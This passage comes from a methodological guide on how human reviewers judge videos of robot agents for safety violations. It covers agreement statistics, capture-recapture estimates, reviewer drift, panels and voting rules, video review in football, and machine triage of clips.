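A wide tolerance pairs events that are probably unrelated, such as those at 47 and 55 seconds, while a narrow one excludes the largest timing differences and so makes the average difference look small. The team should therefore choose the tolerance before comparing any times, and report the share of events matched along with the average difference. A tolerance of several seconds is too loose if the times will be used to test a monitor that has half a second to react.

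The average can also hide a consistent bias. In the example, the second reviewer is later in every pair, perhaps because the first marks the earliest sign of a collision and the second waits for a clear view. The team can detect this bias by averaging the differences with their signs. If the signed average is close to zero but the unsigned average is large, the reviewers are imprecise, but neither is consistently earlier than the other.

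HomeSafe-Bench used an intraclass correlation to measure agreement between its annotators' times. In its simplest form, this correlation is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true times across videos and E is the variance of a reviewer's errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of one second and the true times have a standard deviation of ten seconds, the correlation is 100/101, or 0.99. For equally precise reviewers watching short clips whose true times have a standard deviation of only one second, it is 0.5.

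Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on the material as well as the reviewers. The HomeSafe-Bench annotators differed by more seconds about the end of an event than about the onset of danger, yet their correlation was higher for the end, probably because end times varied more from one video to another. The difference in seconds is more useful for deciding whether annotations are precise enough.

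### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two independent reviewers can also help a team estimate how many violations both missed, through a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the size of wild animal populations. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that every flag in the worked example is correct. The second reviewer found 10 of the 20 violations that the first reviewer found, which suggests that the second reviewer catches 50% of all violations. The second reviewer found 20 violations, so the estimated total is 40. In general, the estimate is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of violations both found, here 20 × 20 / 10.

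The reviewers found 30 violations between them, so about 10 of the estimated 40 remain among the 970 clips that both passed. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 10 clips. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 50 for the total number of violations.

The method assumes that a violation one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other. This is rarely true, because some violations are easier than others for everyone. Suppose there are really 50 violations, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 10 obvious ones and a 30% chance of catching each of 40 subtle ones. Each reviewer then finds 8 + 12 = 20 on average, of which the other also finds 6.4 + 3.6 = 10. These are the counts in the example, so the estimate is still 40, but the reviewers have missed 20 violations instead of 10.

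More generally, if N is the true number of violations, h is the average hit rate and v is the variance of the hit rate across violations, the estimate is about N × h² / (h² + v). The more the violations vary in difficulty, the further the estimate falls below N.

The worst case is a violation that neither reviewer could have seen. If the robot's arm hid another 20 collisions from the camera, the counts would not change, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true number was 70. Reviewers who have the same training or tend to watch the same part of the screen will also miss some of the same violations. The estimate of 40 is therefore probably a minimum.

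Other errors make the estimate too high. If 5 of the 10 clips that each reviewer flagged alone were false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23, so the team should check the flags before using the formula. Dividing the work can have the same effect. If one reviewer watches the gripper and the other watches the elbow, they will find few of the same violations, even if together they miss very few.

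### What to report

A team could report the worked example as follows: "Two reviewers independently judged 1,000 clips. Both flagged 10, each flagged another 10 alone, and neither flagged 970. Positive agreement was 50% (95% interval 32% to 68%) and kappa was 0.49."

The four counts matter most, because readers can calculate any of the measures from them. They also distinguish cases that look the same in the summary figures. Suppose the first reviewer had flagged 30 clips and the second had flagged only 10, all of them among the 30. Percent agreement would still be 98% and positive agreement 50%, and kappa would be 0.49, even though one reviewer flagged three times as many clips as the other. Capture-recapture would give a total of 30 violations, with none missed. Shankar and Bangdiwala discuss tables in which such a difference between reviewers makes kappa noticeably higher, though that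 is not a reason to prefer reviewers who differ.

The interval is wide because positive agreement depends only on the 30 clips that at least one reviewer flagged, so the total of 1,000 clips greatly overstates the amount of data behind the estimate. To halve the interval's width, the team would need about four times as many flagged clips, which means reviewing about 4,000 clips in total at the same prevalence.

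The report should also state the prevalence, or the best estimate of it, and how the team chose the clips. If the team added known violations to the batch, readers can't expect the same agreement on ordinary footage.

Finally, the figures should come from verdicts that reviewers gave before any discussion. All three of Nanyonga and colleagues' experts approved the final annotations for all 300 reports, but that shows only that they accepted the result of their discussion. The earlier records for 68 reports were unusable, mostly because one expert's answers carried the wrong case numbers, so the agreement figures cover the other 232. Zhang and colleagues recorded how many annotators chose each verdict but not who they were, so they couldn't tell whether one annotator was stricter than the others. A team can avoid both problems by saving each verdict with the clip's number and a code for the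 reviewer, and locking the record before anyone discusses the clips.

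## Keeping reviewers' standards from drifting

Reviewers who agree well in January may apply the same codebook differently by June. This is coder drift, also known as observer drift in behavioral research.

### Individual and shared drift

Suppose two reviewers watch the same 1,000 clips, using the rule that a robot must stay at least ten centimeters from a person's hand. The robot breaks the rule in 100 clips, but in 40 of those it never comes closer than five centimeters. A reviewer who sees many such clips in which nobody gets hurt may gradually stop flagging them, in effect applying a five-centimeter limit instead.

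| | First reviewer's hit rate | Second reviewer's hit rate | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has drifted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second has drifted | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Both have drifted | 60% | 60% | 100% |

When one reviewer's standards drift, their agreement with other reviewers falls, so a team can detect the drift by giving some clips to two people. If all the reviewers drift together, agreement and kappa stay the same. The team would see only that its reported violation rate had fallen, for example from 10% to 6%, and would probably conclude that the robot had become safer.

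Teams can accidentally encourage reviewers to drift together. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* describes an experiment in which observers worked in pairs, and researchers compared each person's records with the partner's and with a reference record. Pairs who learned both results kept improving on both measures. Pairs who learned only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more but became less accurate. Pairs who got no feedback became worse on both measures. A team that shows reviewers only how often they match their colleagues may therefore be training them to make the same mistakes.

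Pairs can also develop their own standards. In a master's thesis from the 1970s, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman had 16 students record disruptive behavior from videotapes of nursery-school children. Agreement averaged 70% between partners but 62% between students from different pairs. Half the pairs had learned the code from a trainer, and the other half had worked out their own interpretation. Both groups averaged 66% agreement, so the agreement figures alone would not have revealed that the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior.

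### When reviewers think nobody is checking

Several experiments from the 1970s found that observers became less accurate once they believed checks had stopped. In *Reliability assessment of observation data*, Reid (1970) told observers that nobody could check their accuracy, then checked it secretly. Every observer became less accurate. *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (Taplin and Reid, 1973) reports that their accuracy fell by an average of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of secret checks. Reid's observers used 33 categories after a median of only six hours' training, so the difficulty of the coding scheme may have contributed.

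Taplin and Reid ran a similar experiment with 18 students and a slightly simpler code. Each day, the students watched a new five-minute film segment of mothers and children in a living room. Each student trained until they matched the researchers' reference record at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. The researchers then told six students that checks had ended, six that checks would happen on announced days, and six that someone would later check a random 20% of their work.

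Average accuracy fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% in the next session, and stayed between 57% and 71% for the rest of the experiment. The drop was sudden, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for it. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, so there is no clear evidence that the threat of random checks helped. However, groups of six are too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

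Some of the drop may have other causes. Training ended as soon as a student had two good days, and some of those days were probably lucky. Feedback stopped when training did. The students were also less accurate on more complex segments (correlation −0.52), so harder footage could have lowered their scores.

The announced checks are better evidence that reviewers' beliefs matter. Students who expected them were significantly more accurate on the announced days than on the days before and after, while the other two groups showed no significant change.

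In *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, Reid and DeMaster found the same pattern in two small pilot studies of people observing preschool children. When two observers thought checks had ended, their agreement fell from 82% to 27% in one day and never exceeded 42% in the next nine sessions. Two other pairs, who knew that checks would be announced, agreed 57% to 66% of the time on ordinary days and 76% and 72% on the two check days. These four observers' agreement also rose almost to the training standard on the day they happened to attend a lecture describing Reid's earlier use of secret checks, but fell again the next day.

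The size of the effect varies widely. Wildman's students agreed 68% of the time when they knew about a check and 64% when they didn't, a much smaller difference than in the pilots. People reviewing agent videos may also behave differently because they know anyone can replay the recording later. Still, a hit rate from an announced test probably overstates how well reviewers do on ordinary days.

### Knowing the checker and expecting a result

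Reviewers can also adapt their standards to whoever is checking them. For *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), Romanczyk and colleagues gave two assessors different versions of the same behavior code. When observers knew that one of the assessors was checking them, they consistently agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they didn't know they were being checked, they agreed substantially less with both assessors and recorded less of the disruptive behavior than either assessor did.

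Experience did not prevent this. Taplin and Reid report that Romanczyk's observers had at least three months' training and experience and used only nine categories, yet their agreement fell more than the accuracy of Reid's observers did. If agent reviewers know that their team leader ignores light contacts, they may ignore them too whenever the leader is checking. The check would then mostly measure how well they know the leader's preferences.

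Expectations about the result are another source of bias. In 1967, Scott, Burton and Yarrow reported that the senior researcher's records supported the study's hypothesis more than those of observers who didn't know it. This evidence is weak because the observers had too little training and their reliability was very uneven.

In 1974, Kent and colleagues tested the effect of expectations more directly by giving observers different predictions about whether children's behavior would improve. The predictions influenced observers' overall impressions of change but did not detectably affect their records of specific behaviors. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that a policy is the new "safety-tuned" version may be more biased when answering "was this safe?" than when answering "did the elbow touch the glass?" This is another reason to prefer narrow questions, though applying the finding to agents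 is an inference.

### Why reviewing agents invites drift

Developers keep changing the agents that reviewers watch, which can shift the reviewers' standards. An early policy might knock glasses over, while a later one only brushes against them. A reviewer may consider a light touch too trivial to report after weeks of broken glasses, but serious after weeks of clean runs. As violations become rarer, reviewers may also demand more evidence before flagging one, which would make an improving policy look even better than it is.

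People's standards for language models seem to have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed votes in which people compared two models' answers and could respond that both were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly over time for 17 of 18 models that had not changed, so anyone tracking those 17 separately would have concluded that they were getting worse. The average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month, or about 17 points if it continued for a year.

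The study then estimated each month's shift from pairs of unchanged models that excluded the model in question. Subtracting this shift reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Harder questions from users could also push up the share of "both are bad" votes, but this correction would remove most of the rise whether the questions or the voters' standards had changed. A safety team can isolate changes in its reviewers by showing them exactly the same footage each month.

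In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves that included the same control ideas. The change in the control ideas' ratings showed how far standards had shifted. The researchers had tuned their AI system to the criteria people used in the first wave, so they had to correct for this shift to judge whether its ideas had improved. An automatic safety checker trained on last year's verdicts could have a similar problem, since it would keep applying last year's standards.

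Reviewers may also change their criteria because they learn from what they see. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners evaluate how a language model picked out names and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns.

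In a study by Shankar and colleagues, some participants went back and changed earlier grades. But one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they no longer considered bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The researchers conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before they have seen the outputs.

If a robot learns to nudge glasses gently out of its way, a rule written for accidental collisions may no longer fit, and reviewers need to be able to say so. But if each reviewer privately decides whether nudging is acceptable, the team can't compare the new policy with the old one. Shankar and colleagues point to a solution from teachers, who revise the marking scheme when students make unexpected mistakes and then regrade the earlier work.

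Each session in their study lasted only 45 to 75 minutes, so it shows how criteria change while people learn a new task, but not how much trained reviewers change over months. More experience may not be enough to make reviewers accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds without necessarily applying them more accurately.

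### Procedures that limit drift

The steps below address different causes of drift. Each has some basis in the studies above or in other observational research, but it is an inference that they carry over to agent video.

1. Hide reference clips in every batch. These are clips with settled verdicts, including safe ones that look unsafe, and they should resemble ordinary work. Their share of the batch should stay about the same from month to month, because a change in prevalence can change the hit rate by itself.
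2. Mix policy versions in random order. Suppose two versions both violate a rule in 10% of runs, but reviewers' hit rate falls from 90% to 75% between the month they review the first and the month they review the second. Ignoring false alarms, they will flag 9% of the first version's runs and 7.5% of the second's, so the second will look safer. If the team keeps some of the first version's runs and mixes them with the second's, the drift will affect both.
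3. Conceal version names, including in file names and on-screen labels. If some reviewers have to know the version, the team can compare their verdicts with those of reviewers who don't. *Field evaluation of observer bias* describes a family therapy project that took this approach. Five of its seven observers knew which families were receiving treatment and two did not.
4. Have reviewers re-score some of their own old clips without seeing their earlier verdicts. In *Comment to J. Rojahn*, Ellgring discusses a proposal that observers should agree with their own earlier records more than 80% of the time. For rare violations, the team should use positive agreement here too.
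5. Compare verdicts with an outside standard, such as contact-sensor data or the verdicts of experts who don't work with the team. Re-scoring can't replace this step, because a reviewer who has always misunderstood a rule may be perfectly consistent.
6. Date every codebook change and keep the old wording. When a rule changes, reviewers should score a sample of old clips under both versions, so that the team can tell how much of any change in the violation rate comes from the new rule.

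Education researchers use similar methods to keep classroom observers consistent. *Foundations of Observation* (2016), a guide from the testing organization ETS, covers videos that experts have scored in advance, certification of observers and monitoring after certification. Expert-scored videos can also help correct results afterwards. In *Observations of classroom instruction and rater error*, White used a set from each of five Nordic countries to estimate differences between raters, then adjusted the scores for 390 filmed lessons. A safety team could adjust its scores in the same way, but this would not identify the individual violations that reviewers had missed.

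Reviewers need feedback on their accuracy, but telling them the answer to a hidden clip makes that clip less useful for later checks, so the team should keep one set of clips for practice with feedback and another for measurement. It should also avoid updating the verdicts on the measurement clips to match what reviewers currently think, because the check would then no longer detect drift in their standards.

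Automatic checkers can also drift when a developer replaces the underlying model or edits its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated this in one test by switching to a smaller model, and in another by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever two scores seemed to fit. The team should record the checker's version and instructions with each verdict, and run it on the same reference clips as the human reviewers.

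### How many hidden clips a check needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 36 of 40 hidden violations one month and 30 of 40 the next. The hit rate has fallen from 90% to 75%, but the drop could be due to chance. If the reviewer's true hit rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, puts this probability at 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 1 percentage point to a fall of 31.

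A p-value above the usual 5% threshold doesn't show that the reviewer is still reliable. If the true hit rate had fallen from 90% to 75%, a check with 40 hidden violations each month would detect the change only about 42% of the time. The team would need about 100 hidden violations a month for an 80% chance of detecting it, and nearly 700 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%.

Those figures assume different clips each month. Reusing the same clips can give a clearer answer because their difficulty stays the same. If the reviewer missed six clips they had caught before and caught none they had missed, the p-value would be 0.03. If they missed ten they had caught before but caught the four they had missed, it would be 0.18, even though the totals are identical. Reviewers may remember the clips, however, so the team should leave a long gap before repeating them and avoid especially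 memorable ones.

Shared drift is easier to detect because the team can combine its reviewers' results. If five reviewers each watch 40 different hidden violations a month, and together they go from catching 180 of the 200 to catching 150, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The combined result may still hide one reviewer who has drifted much further than the rest.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests a reviewer every month at the 5% threshold has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent and the reviewer's standards never change. The team can instead use "anytime-valid" tests like those in *Who Drifted*, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm however often the team checks the results.

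In the example, the sensible response is to add more hidden clips to the reviewer's next few batches and examine the ones they miss. If most of the new misses involve light contact, the reviewer may have started to treat it as acceptable, and discussing that rule with them may be enough. If the misses include obvious collisions, fatigue or inattention is more likely.

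## Second reviewers, panels and machine assistance

Even reviewers who apply a consistent standard miss some violations, so a team may add a second reviewer, a panel or an automatic checker. How much this helps depends on how the team combines the verdicts and how often the reviewers miss the same violations.

### What extra reviewers add

Suppose two reviewers each have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 3%, and their errors are independent. If the team flags a rollout whenever either reviewer objects, it misses only the violations that both reviewers miss, which is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The hit rate rises to 91%, but the false alarm rate also rises, to 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, because either reviewer can raise a false alarm.

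A panel of three that flags a rollout when at least two members object has a hit rate of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%, and a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The table shows how these and other rules perform on 10,000 rollouts, 100 of which contain a violation.

| The team flags a rollout if | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only reviewer objects | 70% | 3% | 70 | 297 |
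| Both of two reviewers object | 49% | 0.1% | 49 | 9 |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 91% | 5.9% | 91 | 585 |
| At least two of three object | 78% | 0.3% | 78 | 26 |
| Any of three objects | 97% | 8.7% | 97 | 865 |

The best rule depends on what the team does with the flags. If someone checks every flag, the either-of-two rule suits a safety team because it finds 21 more violations than a single reviewer, with about 14 extra false alarms for each additional violation. If the flags go straight into a published violation rate, the two-of-three rule is far better. Its 104 flags give a rate of 1.04%, compared with a true rate of 1% and 6.8% under the either-of-two rule. The close match is partly luck, because the 26 false alarms happen to offset the 22 missed violations.

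In a panel of three, the third vote affects the result only when the first two reviewers disagree, which happens on 42 of the violations and 576 of the safe rollouts. If the third reviewer skips the rest, the panel needs about 20,600 viewings instead of 30,000.

A third reviewer who checks the flagged rollouts should know what each flag refers to. If they watched the 676 rollouts flagged under the either-of-two rule without that information, and caught violations at the usual 70% rate, they would confirm only about 64 of the 91 violations, fewer than one reviewer finds alone. Giving them the time of the suspected contact should prevent most of this loss.

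### When reviewers miss the same violations

The 91% figure holds only if the second reviewer catches 70% of what the first one missed. If the first reviewer's hit rate is H and the second reviewer catches a share k of the first one's misses, the pair's hit rate is H + (1 − H)k.

Suppose the robot's arm hides 25 of the 100 violations from the camera, and each reviewer finds 70 of the other 75. Each reviewer still has a hit rate of 70%, but k is only about 16%, so the pair finds 75% of violations instead of 91%, and adding more reviewers could not raise that above 75%. A team can measure k with seeded violations by counting how many of one reviewer's misses the other caught.

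Adding reviewers to a panel that decides by majority can also make it worse at finding subtle violations. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* recounts Condorcet's eighteenth-century proof that a majority of independent voters is almost certain to be right if there are enough of them. The proof requires each voter to be right more often than wrong. If each reviewer has only a 30% chance of noticing a light touch, a majority of three will notice it 22% of the time, and a majority of five only 16% of the time.

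An experiment with security footage suggests that poor video limits what a panel can add. In *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, Mileva and Burton (2019) asked people to find a particular person in two-minute clips from a busy railway station. Viewers could pause and rewind and had as long as they wanted. The researchers then combined individual answers into random groups and took each group's majority answer. With high-definition footage, groups of three did better than individuals, and groups of seven did better still. With standard-definition footage, grouping helped very little, and groups larger than three did no better than groups of three. Mileva and Burton suggest that the poorer video lacked the information viewers needed.

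Giving each viewer better information could help more than adding viewers. In one of the experiments, matching the accuracy of a single person who had three photos of the target required a majority vote of 19 people who had only one. For a robotics team, a second camera angle may likewise help more than a second reviewer, though the size of that effect for agent video is unknown.

### Evidence on pooling expert judgments

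Much of the evidence on pooling comes from medicine. Ten people independently diagnosed each of 1,333 cases, and Ralf Kurvers and colleagues pooled their answers. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* explains that each person ranked possible diagnoses. Under one scoring rule, a diagnosis earned one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on, and the diagnosis with the most points became the group's answer. Individuals were right 46% of the time and groups of ten 76%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*.

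Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* that even two physicians' combined diagnosis lists were more accurate than one physician's, and that accuracy kept rising with group size up to nine.

Pooling will probably improve safety verdicts less than it improved these diagnoses. When a question has hundreds of possible answers, people who are wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common even if few people give it. When the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so the right one needs a majority.

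Pooling has also helped with simpler judgments. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, adding independent readings of spine images raised the hit rate and lowered the false alarm rate. The groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally skilled. *Diagnoses*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development release on earlier work by Kurvers and colleagues, similarly recommends considering doctors' accuracy when forming groups, such as pairs who read the same mammogram.

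If one reviewer has a hit rate of 90% and two others have hit rates of 50%, a majority vote finds 70% of violations. That is 20 percentage points lower than the best reviewer alone, though the panel will also raise fewer false alarms. A team that has measured its reviewers with seeded violations can avoid such panels or give the best reviewer more weight.

### When only one reviewer saw it

Suppose three reviewers watch a video of the kitchen robot putting a plate away. Two follow the plate, and the third happens to be looking at the robot's elbow when it hits a glass. A majority vote would wrongly label the run safe because two of the three reviewers missed the collision.

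Visual search often produces this situation. In *The wisdom of crowds for visual search*, Juni and Eckstein found that pooling judgments helped more when people had to search an image than when they all judged a single known location. In the search task, averaging people's confidence gave better decisions than counting votes. UC Santa Barbara's *The (Extra) Eyes Have It* explains why. People who looked directly at the hidden object were usually very confident that it was there, while those who looked elsewhere tended to report it absent.

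In Juni and Eckstein's *Flexible human collective wisdom*, groups gradually learned to abandon majority rule and follow any minority that was highly confident it had seen a signal. The more readily a group did this, the more accurate its decisions were.

Confidence is less useful in other tasks. Kramer and Javorková (2025) tested ways to combine people's judgments of whether two photos showed the same face. The majority answer worked best, and weighting answers by confidence didn't improve on it. The two results are compatible because everyone in the face task saw the same photos, so a confident person had no better evidence than anyone else.

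*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* found that groups with an even number of members made better decisions when their votes were weighted by confidence. In groups of five, seven or nine, even the best weighting method only matched the majority vote. Some of the benefit in even-sized groups may therefore have come from breaking ties.

For agent video, a sensible compromise is to look more closely at a rollout whenever any reviewer reports a specific event at a specific time, even if all the others saw nothing. Once all the reviewers are looking at the same moment, as in the face task, a majority vote on what it shows makes more sense.

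### Video review in football

Football has tested second review on a large scale. The video assistant referee (VAR) checks goals, penalties, red cards and cases of mistaken identity, and can advise the referee to change a decision or review it on a pitchside monitor. *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz et al., 2020) studied 2,195 matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, which took a median of 22 seconds, and 795 led to a formal review. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, so review removed nearly four fifths of the errors.

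These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychology at the screen* that Spitz and colleagues left out "grey zone" incidents on which their panels of five to ten referees disagreed. The 98.3% therefore covers only incidents on which the experts agreed. An agent benchmark that discards disputed rollouts will overstate its reviewers' accuracy in the same way.

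Official figures from England are lower. A Premier League panel of three former players or coaches, one league representative and one representative of the refereeing body assesses the important decisions in every match. According to the Premier League, by 9 September 2026 the panel had judged 56 incidents from the new season and considered 84% of the referees' original decisions correct, rising to 96% after video review. In this small sample, errors fell from about nine to two. Partway through the 2024–25 season, the league reported similar rates of 86% and 96%.

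### What a high threshold does

On matters of judgment, a video assistant referee (VAR) is supposed to intervene only when the referee has made a "clear and obvious" error, not whenever the two disagree. According to the Premier League, its panel therefore votes on whether the referee was wrong and, if so, whether the error was clear and obvious.

BBC Sport obtained the panel's verdicts for the whole 2025–26 season, which show the effect of this threshold. Video review overturned 105 decisions, and the panel thought only three of those changes were mistakes. But 51 wrong decisions stood. The VAR should have intervened in 20 of these cases, the referee rejected good advice in two, and the error was not clear enough to justify intervention in the other 29. Video review thus corrected 102 of 153 wrong decisions, or two thirds. The share was probably lower for fouls and handballs, because the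 total includes offside decisions, which are mostly matters of fact.

A high threshold can reduce total errors when most first decisions are right. Suppose a second reviewer reconsiders 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong. The table compares two thresholds at the same sensitivity (d′ of about 2.7).

| Threshold for overturning | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Errors that remain |
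|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 72 | 82 |
| High | 60 | 7 | 47 |

The high threshold leaves 40 of the original errors in place, compared with 10 under the low one, but avoids 65 needless reversals. It also favors the first reviewer's verdict. If the first reviewer calls a doubtful contact safe, a second reviewer who thinks it was probably a violation has to let that verdict stand.

A missed violation is usually worse than an unnecessary second look, so a safety team could reopen a "safe" verdict on any specific doubt. Dismissing an "unsafe" verdict should require clear evidence, such as a second camera angle that shows a gap between the elbow and the glass.

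Reviewers can also disagree about whether an error meets the threshold for intervention. When Newcastle's Dan Burn stood on a Brentford player's foot, all five panelists thought the referee should have given a penalty, but only three thought the VAR should have intervened. Eight of the season's 20 missed interventions were decided by 3–2 votes like this one, so the count would have been 12 if one panelist in each majority had voted differently.

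This makes season-to-season comparisons uncertain. The panel counted 38 VAR errors in 2022–23, 31 in 2023–24, 18 in 2024–25 and 25 in 2025–26. Between the last two seasons, missed interventions rose from 13 to 20 and wrong interventions fell from five to three. VARs may have become more reluctant to intervene, but a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Settling disagreements

When reviewers disagree about a rollout, a team can count votes, let the reviewers discuss the case or ask a senior person to decide. Voting is quick and needs no meeting, but it can discard what only one reviewer saw. A large majority also isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) compared nine kinds of yes-or-no question and found that the relationship between majority size and accuracy varied widely. A team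 would need seeded violations to learn how often a 3–0 vote is correct for its own rollouts.

Discussion lets the person who noticed the elbow show the others the right frame. It can also lead people to defer to a confident or senior colleague. Walker and colleagues describe a study of the top Dutch league in which VARs who were younger, less experienced or lower in rank recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to reject their advice. Their advice may have been worse, or referees may have given it less weight because of who it came from. A team can rule out the second possibility by hiding reviewers' names from whoever makes the final decision.

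The Premier League's panelists receive the clips in advance, but they also watch and discuss them together before voting. A 5–0 vote may therefore mean that five people independently reached the same conclusion or that one person persuaded the other four. If each panelist also recorded a verdict before the meeting, the league could tell these cases apart.

Senior adjudication concentrates expert time on the hardest cases. For Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, a benchmark of computer-use agents, two senior reviewers examined each run on which three annotators had disagreed and settled it together. The labeling took about 800 hours for 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final set. This design corrects many individual errors, but a run that all three annotators misjudge never reaches the senior reviewers.

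Whichever method the team uses, it should keep the verdicts that reviewers locked before any discussion. With these records, the team can measure agreement and preserve dissenting verdicts that discussion might hide. It can also check whether adjudication improves verdicts by counting, on clips with known answers, how often adjudication changed a wrong verdict to a right one and how often it did the reverse.

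The adjudicator also needs the "cannot tell" option, because a senior reviewer can't see a contact hidden behind the robot's arm any better than a junior one can.

### Letting a machine choose what people watch

An automatic checker can rank rollouts so that people watch the riskiest first, or it can clear those that look safe so that nobody watches them. Ranking changes only the viewing order if people eventually watch every rollout, but stopping partway down the list in effect clears the rest.

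*From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, Scale Labs, July 2026) describes a system that checks videos of people demonstrating tasks for robots to learn from. Its best model for first-person videos was a set of decision trees, rather than a large vision-language model, and used simple measurements such as blur, duration and hand position. Given one good clip and one bad clip chosen at random, it ranked the bad one as riskier about 80% of the time.

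They then looked at what happened when the model automatically approved the clips it was most confident about. When it approved half of all clips, it let through 4% of those with badly positioned hands and 17% of those in which the person leaned on something for support. When it approved 70%, it let through 52% of the clips with the leaning fault. Random approval would have let through about 70%, so at that rate the model was not much better than chance at catching this fault.

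These are faults in training data, and safety violations could be easier or harder to detect. Scale sells data services for robotics, so it has an interest in the results, although the article warns against letting the model reject clips by itself. The most transferable finding is probably that the miss rate depends on the type of fault. The model caught nearly all clips in which nothing happened, because it only had to count distinct frames. Demonstrations that made no sense were the hardest to catch. In one, a person sprayed a knife instead of sharpening it, but the video's motion, lighting and length were all normal.

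Clearing rollouts can still help a team find more violations if the team uses the time saved for second reviews. The table applies Scale Labs' miss rates to the 10,000 rollouts from the start of this section. Reviewers again have a hit rate of 70% and make independent errors, and the team flags a rollout if anyone objects.

| Rollouts the machine clears | Violations it clears | Reviewers for each remaining rollout | Total viewings | Violations found |
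|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 87 |
| 50% | 17 | 2 | 10,000 | 76 |
| 70% | 52 | 3 | 9,000 | 47 |

At half coverage, the team finds more violations for the same amount of work, even with the higher miss rate. At 70%, the machine clears so many violations that a third reviewer can't make up for them. The gain at half coverage also depends on the second reviewer catching violations the first one misses. If the pair's hit rate is only 75%, as when a quarter of the violations aren't visible on camera, the third row falls to 62, which is worse than not using the machine.

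Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer. Choghari and colleagues had a vision-language model judge whole clips and then check its own verdicts. The second pass made the system more cautious about rejecting clips but no more useful, presumably because the model had the same weaknesses both times. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier can run its scoring steps several times and take a majority vote, which evens out random variation but can't correct a mistake that appears in every run.

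Rankings can also depend on irrelevant clues. The identity of the person who recorded a clip predicted faults well by itself, but adding it made Scale Labs' combined model worse, probably because the model had learned to rely on that identity instead of the video. A safety checker that is given the policy version could similarly clear a new kind of violation because earlier versions rarely caused problems.

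### Showing reviewers the machine's verdict

A machine's verdict can help a reviewer notice something, but it can also replace the reviewer's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer even when the evidence contradicts it.

Suppose a machine flags 80 of 100 violations. A person who judges independently and has a 70% hit rate should catch 14 of the other 20, so together they find 94. If the person sees the machine's "safe" verdict first and drops half of their objections, they catch only 7, and the total falls to 87. If the person always defers to the machine, the total is 80, the same as without human review.

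In the most direct experiment with agents, people changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were correcting mistakes or deferring to the verifier. Human advice raises a comparable problem in football, where Walker and colleagues found that Premier League referees changed 95% of the decisions they reviewed on the monitor (233 of 245) over four seasons. This doesn't prove that the referees were deferring, since video assistant referees send them to the monitor only for apparent errors, and the league's panel agreed with nearly all the changes.

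The few cases of bad advice are more revealing. In BBC Sport's figures for 2025–26, referees accepted all three wrong interventions. They also rejected four reviews, two of them wrongly, so they seem to have followed bad advice three times and resisted it twice. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a second look by someone who already knows the recommended answer is not a dependable safeguard.

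People can also trust advice too little. *They don't Know Better than I do* found that people making visual judgments preferred to look for themselves, even in a setting where the crowd was always more accurate than the individual. Its review of earlier work notes that people tend to favor their own first judgment over advice. Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's may therefore reduce deference but make some of them defend a mistake.

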